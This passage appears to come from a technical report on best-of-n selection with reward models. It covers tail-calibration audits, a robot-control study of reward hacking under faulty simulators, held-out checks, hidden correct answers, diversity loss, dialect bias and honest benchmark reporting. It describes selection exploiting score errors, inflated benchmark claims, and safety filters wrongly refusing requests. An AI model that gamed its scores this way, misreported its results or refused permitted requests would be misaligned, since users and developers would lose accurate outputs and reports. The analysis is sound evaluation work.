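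Reward-model scores have no fixed zero point, so one model may score every candidate lower than the other models do. This doesn't change which candidate has the highest average score, but it can make the lowest score meaningless, because that score may always come from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the models to keep their scores centered near zero.

Running five reward models also takes about five times the computation of running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation because the models share most of their parameters, but the results on pretraining suggest that such models will also share more of their errors.

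### Tail calibration

A developer can also test before deployment whether a particular score is likely to fail. Best-of-64 shows an output from the generator's top 1% by score about half the time, so the test has to concentrate on the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this tail calibration. Their audit works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidates for each test prompt, score them, and label each one correct or incorrect.
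2. Rank each prompt's candidates by score, and calculate how often the candidates at each rank are correct.
3. Compare the top ranks with the average of all ranks. If the top ranks are correct less often, the score is worse than a random choice where it matters most.
4. If so, use half of the prompts to choose the number of candidates that gives the highest accuracy.
5. Check on the other half that this limit really improves accuracy.

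The audit depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model's scale doesn't matter. It requires correctness labels, unlike the stopping rule that Yano and colleagues based on tail competition.

Gui and colleagues applied it to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidates per prompt. The top-ranked candidates did worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, gave the best accuracy with two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others gave worse results than a single draw from the start, including Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of these four. In the six bad combinations, limiting the number of candidates raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Rank-based soft selection produced the same gain.

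A simpler test, how accurately a reward model ranks correct candidates above incorrect ones, was almost as good as the audit at predicting where a limit would help. The audit's main advantage is that it also shows how many candidates are safe to draw.

Testing a selection step on a small pool of candidates can't rule out failures with larger pools. If the score is wrong only for the highest-scoring 0.1% of outputs, best-of-32 selects one of those outputs in about 3% of requests, and best-of-1,000 does so in 63%. A test with 32 candidates per prompt would therefore give almost no warning of the failures at 1,000.

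If true quality falls as n grows, that is good evidence that n has become too large, but not proof that quality will keep falling. Gui and colleagues prove that true quality changes direction no more often as n grows than average quality does as the score percentile rises. Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that true quality changes direction at most once, which does not hold in general. For example, if average quality at percentile u were u − 0.4u¹⁰ + 0.1u¹⁰⁰, best-of-n would reach 0.72 with nine candidates, fall to 0.68 with about 90, and then rise towards 0.70.

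The developer should repeat the audit after changing how the reward model receives its input. When Gui and colleagues left out the question and gave the Tulu reward model only the answers, the number of candidates at which selection worked best fell from 64 to 4. Replacing the question with a placeholder caused no such drop, so the changed input format may have been the cause.

### A test on robot control

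In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots. A robot-control model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do and scores it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carries out the best sequence for five steps, then the process repeats.

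The researchers put three kinds of error into the simulator used for scoring: noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responds too weakly, and one that responds too strongly. The table gives percentages of 600 attempts per setting, with 75 candidates. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
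|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in positions | 44.5 | 45.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 | 52.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. Soft selection therefore helped only slightly with noisy positions and somewhat more with the other two errors. Even the larger gains are uncertain, because a difference of four percentage points is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the attempts are independent. Each soft result also comes from one of the better of four settings of λ, tested on the same tasks. Choosing among noisy results in this way is subject to the winner's curse, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks. The best λ also differed between the three errors, and a developer would rarely know which error a real system has.

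Adjusting the balance between safety and progress was no more reliable. Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for each error. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it was too weak. For noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but so did violations, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

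A safety filter didn't solve the problem either. The researchers went back over recorded decisions with noisy positions and removed every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The best remaining candidate was still unsafe in 95 decisions when there were five candidates, and in 161 when there were 75. The simulator had predicted that these actions were safe, so catching them requires evidence other than its predictions.

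### Exact checks before learned scores

An exact check is the best second source where one exists, because a candidate can't pass it by looking good. The robot study includes a close equivalent, a scoring simulator with no errors. With 75 candidates, it reduced violations to 4.5%, compared with an average of 9.1% for the three faulty simulators. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, the robot succeeded in every attempt with the accurate simulator and almost never with noisy positions.

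Running the exact check first also gives the learned score fewer bad candidates to overrate. In the earlier example where one program in ten is good, the test suite changes the mix that reaches the reward model from one good program for every nine bad ones to two good programs for every bad one. Ehrlich and colleagues' results with CodeMonkeys support this order, although their tests were not exact. A model chose better among the three edits that had passed the most tests than among all ten. Gui and colleagues found all six failures of learned scores in code, where developers can often run tests. The learned score still has to be good at recognizing the bad programs that the tests miss.

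### A judge from a different model family

A judge from the generator's own model family may prefer the generator's style and may have learned the same misconceptions. The evidence that a judge from a different family helps is indirect. Eisenstein and colleagues selected outputs with one reward model, then scored the winners with others. Reward models that shared the first one's pretraining gave the winners higher scores than separately pretrained ones did, so they repeated more of its mistakes. The gap persisted in larger models.

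Their models differed only in random seed and learned from the same collection of text. Models from different companies differ in more ways, so their errors should be less alike. But they also learn from much of the same public text, and in the study of cryptographic software packages they often made the same mistakes. A weak judge from another family can also be worse than a strong one from the same family as the generator, so a developer should compare the two judges on labeled candidates.

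### A check that selection never uses

When a system uses a score to choose outputs, developers can't tell from that score alone whether it is inflated. They need a check that the system doesn't use for selection, such as hidden tests or human ratings. Stroebl and colleagues needed a larger set of tests, which they had kept back, to see that incorrect programs were passing the original ones.

The check should also come from a different source than the score. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained generators with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the scoring models and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2's judgments identified more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. The two evaluators gave similar results for best-of-n with up to 64 candidates.

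An audit with a held-out check needs accurate labels and a wide enough range of cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which is about training on a verifier's verdicts, reports that limited coverage or mistakes in an audit can undermine the corrections based on it. Small declines also take many labels to detect. A developer needs about 6,500 labeled outputs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of good outputs from 80% to 78%. Fewer are enough if both settings use the same prompts.

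The check gradually loses its value if developers use it to choose n, λ or the reward model, because they tend to keep whichever settings happen to do well on it. Gui and colleagues avoided this by using half of the prompts to choose the limit and the other half to measure its effect. A developer who adjusts the system repeatedly will need new held-out prompts for the final measurement.

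## What do users lose when weak candidates are hidden?

No score separates good candidates from bad ones perfectly, so a filter that hides bad answers also hides some good ones. Selection also changes which good answers people see and can make the generator look better than it is.

### Missing answers

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a November 2026 benchmark of six reliability steps, reports that voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records instead of repairing them, although developers often add these steps to correct wrong answers. A weak first extraction step limited how many usable records the system produced, and no later check could make up for it. InfoQ recommends improving that step before adding checks, and replacing generation with a fixed lookup where possible, such as finding a city's postal code in a table instead of having several models vote on it.

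*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured accuracy and yield for the same four models. The models worked as agents with a search tool and answered 200 questions that required facts from several documents, with ten runs per question. The table gives percentages. A single run and a majority vote always produce an answer, so their yield is 100%. The last two columns are for a rule that shows an answer only if three runs agree.

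| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, all three agree | Yield, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting added at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this to systematic mistakes: an early wrong action sets an agent on a wrong path, and the agent often does the same thing in the next run.

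Requiring agreement made the shown answers more accurate for three of the models, but it hid many correct answers. On 1,000 questions like these, one run of GPT-5 would give 796 right answers and 204 wrong ones. The agreement rule would show 486 right answers and 66 wrong ones, withholding 310 right answers to remove 138 wrong ones. With Gemini, the rule withheld 35% of answers and raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, little better than withholding answers at random. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because the automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong over details such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

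Newer models have the same problem. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test that kept an answer only if the model chose it in every ordering of the options. About a fifth of the answers it kept were still wrong. The test kept 80.9% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and 78.5% of those were right. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model, it kept between 63.5% and 76.5%, and 79–81% of those were right.

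Agreement between different models is better evidence, but different models can make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from several companies answer the same questions independently. The models all gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition mathematics problems, 3.0% of the graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. A filter that showed only unanimous answers would still show those wrong answers.

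A high accuracy figure can also hide how few answers a system gives. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) had models fill in road-crash records from police officers' written accounts. Even the model that filled in the most values completed only 43.2% of them, and models that filled in fewer often matched the official record more closely on the values they did fill in. The models agreed almost unanimously on lighting and road surface, but only because they all declined to fill in those fields. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability has to exclude cases where the models all decline to answer.

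### Fewer kinds of answer

Suppose a generator has 1,000 equally likely replies to a prompt, all with different scores. Without selection, two people who send the same prompt get the same reply once in 1,000 times. Best-of-n multiplies that chance by about

n² / (2n − 1)

which is 2.3 with four candidates and 8.3 with 16. After best-of-16, the 1,000 replies provide only as much variety as 121 equally likely ones would without selection.

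Selection can also increase variety. Suppose the generator writes one stock reply 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, and all ten score higher than the stock reply. Best-of-16 then cuts the chance that two people get the same reply from 81% to 11%. A large KL divergence from the reference distribution therefore doesn't always mean less variety. The effect on variety depends on whether the score favors common replies or unusual ones.

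Most of the evidence suggests that the models used to score candidates favor common wording. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports how ten reward models scored single-token replies to simple prompts. All ten tended to give more common words higher scores when the prompt asked for the best thing, and seven did so even when it asked for the worst thing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) includes a research summary in which a judge model rating creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing. The summary also says that judges' apparent preference for their own text may be a preference for text they can easily predict.

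Some of the sameness arises before selection. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also reports that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences when it judges writing. If all 16 candidates are similar, no selection rule can add variety.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found no loss of variety when a reward model chose the better of two candidates, but the test was weak. It measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words across the whole dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio rose slightly after selection, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermarking method and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. By the formula above, best-of-2 makes two people only 1.3 times as likely to get the same reply, so any effect would be small. The ratio also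 pools replies to different prompts, so it would hardly change even if everyone who asked for a bedtime story got the same one.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods keep the best candidate of each kind instead of the best one overall. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, apply this idea to writing with a method called QDAIF. The developer first chooses the ways in which the texts should differ, such as genre and mood, and divides the possibilities into a grid. The system then repeats these steps:

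1. Pick a text at random from the grid.
2. Have a language model write a new text based on it.
3. Have a language model score the new text's quality and decide which cell of the grid it belongs in.
4. Keep the new text if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the text already there.

A text competes only with others of its kind, so a good dark limerick can survive even if every happy sonnet scores higher.

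In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them into a grid of five poetic forms and five moods, and rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers added up the top rating in each of the 25 cells, for a maximum total of 250. After 200 poems, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 99 for rewriting the same starting poem each time and 76 for just asking for 200 poems. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback* describes an earlier experiment with film reviews and a grid of 400 cells, in which QDAIF scored 136 and the baseline 42.

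Much of the benefit may come from asking for variety. Simply asking GPT-4 for poems in randomly chosen forms and moods produced about as high a total score as a version of QDAIF that used the same instructions. The main advantage of building on earlier poems, as QDAIF does, was that the new poems kept some of the earlier imagery, which gives a writer more control.

The gap between methods was also smaller in the human ratings than in the AI ratings. The researchers and some colleagues rated opinion pieces and short stories without knowing which method had produced them. QDAIF scored 0.772 on a combined measure of quality and variety, and repeated sampling from a fixed prompt scored 0.767. QDAIF's average quality was slightly lower (3.90 compared with 4.13). A search that kept only the highest-scoring texts scored lower than both on the combined measure (0.650) and on quality (3.53). Selecting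 for quality alone therefore reduced variety without producing texts that people liked better.

Keeping a winner in every cell also creates more chances to keep a poor output that scored well. In the film-review experiment, the score measured similarity to a reference phrase, and one of the winning reviews of *Die Hard* read "This is review for the movie Die Hard." Bradley and colleagues found that the AI's quality scores mostly matched people's ratings, but less well at the very top of the scale. The method also varies only what the developer specifies. When the grid separated stories with a heroic spy from those with a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters.

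A product can use the idea without the loop by generating 16 candidates, grouping them by kind, removing those below a quality threshold, and showing the best of each kind.

### When to show several candidates

Showing several candidates helps when the user can recognize the right one but the system can't. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tested whether models could predict a particular person's stance. Gemini Flash listed nearly four different stances per task, and the person's actual stance was among them 73.2% of the time. The model chose correctly in only 34.8% of those cases, not much better than the 25% expected from picking one of four at random, so it was right about a quarter of the time overall.

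Suppose that a suggestion expressing the user's own view saves a minute of writing, and that each suggestion takes five seconds to read. Showing only the model's choice saves an average of 10 seconds, while showing all four suggestions saves 24. But someone who asks for the boiling point of a solvent can't tell which of four answers is right, so the extra ones only add reading time and doubt.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of output diversity, lists creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions as tasks that mostly reward variety. Tastes differ on these tasks, so a single ranking may suit nobody. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), a judge model given one expert's earlier ratings reproduced that expert's cautious rating of an idea. When given ratings from several experts instead, it gave the same idea a more generous 4. The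 pooled standard behind that score may not have matched any single expert's.

Voting has a stronger effect on matters of opinion. If a generator gives one view in 60% of its replies and the opposite view in 40%, a majority vote among 25 candidates raises the share of users who see the more common view to 85%, although the vote is not evidence that this view is correct.

### A higher bar for some groups

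*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models scored matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language, and they often gave those texts lower scores. They favored mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language.

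In a hypothetical example, a chatbot replies in the user's dialect. Replies in dialects A and B are equally good, but their scores average 0 for A and −0.3 for B, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The chatbot applies the same score threshold to all users.

| Threshold | Withheld, dialect A | Withheld, dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 61.8% |

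With the most lenient threshold, speakers of dialect B lose a reply about twice as often as speakers of dialect A. With the strictest threshold, the ratio is smaller, but the gap between the two groups is nearly 12 percentage points. Ranking doesn't remove the difference either. If the system draws eight candidates in each dialect and shows the one with the highest score, that candidate is in dialect B only about 36% of the time.

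A filter that passes the same share of replies for two dialects can still be less useful to speakers of one of them. If its score predicts quality less accurately for that dialect, those speakers see more bad replies and lose more good ones.

The bias can change direction with the task and the underlying model. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that all but two of the reward models tested had a significant average preference between Standard American English and African American vernacular English, but every model's preference changed direction from one kind of task to another. With Ai2's reward models, the average gap was 0.41 in favor of the standard dialect when the underlying model was a base version of Llama 8B, and 0.19 in favor of the vernacular when it was an instruction-tuned version. A fixed bonus for one dialect's scores would therefore correct the bias on some tasks and worsen it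 on others.

The measurements depend on how researchers word the test. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models got 42–59% of one set of moral comparisons right with the original wording and 69–79% when the researchers added an instruction suited to the task. One bias score for the reward model ArmoRM-8B changed from −0.173 to 0.025. Developers should therefore measure group differences with their product's own prompts and format rather than rely on a published bias score.

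Calibrating the score separately for each group and task is a better remedy than a fixed bonus. This requires labels from each group, and users can't give feedback on replies they never see. Certifying a 1% error limit separately for each of ten dialects would take at least 3,000 passed outputs, compared with 300 for a single group.

### When a selected output passes for a typical one

Someone who sees only selected outputs will overestimate the model that produced them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with human preferences, notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n. A programmer who is impressed by such a product and builds an application using single calls to the same model will probably get worse replies.

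Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way unless the developer also publishes the score for a single attempt. OpenHands reported both for SWE-bench Verified, with 60.6% for one attempt and 66.4% with selection among five attempts. Only the first figure describes what a user gets from running the agent once.

The number of attempts means little unless users also know how the system chose among them. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.3 70B with 100 attempts per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. At least one attempt was right for 82.8% of questions, but a majority vote was right for only 45.5%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 95.2% and 30.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The smaller model's 95.2% therefore mostly reflects varied guessing.

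Selection rules also differ widely in accuracy. Liu applied several of them to the same 12 candidates for each of 674 olympiad problems. Having a model score the candidates gave an accuracy of 62.2%, majority voting gave 65.4%, and choosing the answer favored by a panel of different models gave 72.6%. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%. The other models on the panel solved the problems too, so the 72.6% reflects their ability as well as the generator's.

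A developer should report at least four things:

- the average score of one unselected attempt, measured over several runs. Mehta found that comparing models on a single run each ranked them wrongly 29.3% of the time;
- the number of candidates per request, including any that the system discarded;
- the selection rule, and whether it used other models or information that a user wouldn't have, such as the benchmark's hidden tests;
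- the pass rate of candidates and the yield of the whole system.

A filter's pass rate, the share of candidates it lets through, can reveal a change in candidate quality that is hard to notice from the shown outputs alone. Suppose a filter passes every good candidate and 5% of bad ones. If the share of bad candidates rises from 20% to 40%, the error rate among shown outputs rises only from 1.2% to 3.2%, but the pass rate drops from 81% to 62%.

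For some uses, the developer should also report how often every attempt succeeds. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, at least one of ten attempts is almost certain to be right, but all ten are right only 35% of the time. Mehta cites an agent benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time in one attempt, but in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get an easy question right on every attempt. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model scored 92.4%.

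### What filtering saves

A filter also spares people errors and the time they would spend on them. In Mehta's test, the agreement rule withheld more than two of GPT-5's right answers for every wrong one it removed. That can still be worthwhile if wrong answers waste enough time. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty, showing every answer to 1,000 questions saves about 1,800 minutes, while showing only unanimous answers saves about 2,900. If a wrong answer wastes only ten minutes, showing every answer saves about 5,900 minutes, while showing only unanimous answers saves about 4,200.

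The rule has a net benefit for GPT-5 when a wrong answer does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. The break-even point is 1.4 for Llama, whose mistakes varied more between runs, and 2.5 for Claude. These figures leave out the computation for two extra runs and assume that showing nothing does no harm. The rule looks worse if people need an answer and can't get one elsewhere, as can happen when a safety filter wrongly refuses a request.

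When users didn't ask for the output, saving their attention matters more than showing them every candidate. For example, programmers would probably have rejected nearly all the code completions that CDHF hid. Showing every candidate would also leave users to choose among them, and they may have less time than the system and no way to run the tests.

A product can tell users when it has withheld an answer and offer to show it with a warning, so they can still get some of the answers they would otherwise miss. Only people who want the answer spend time on it, but the warning helps only if they check the answer.
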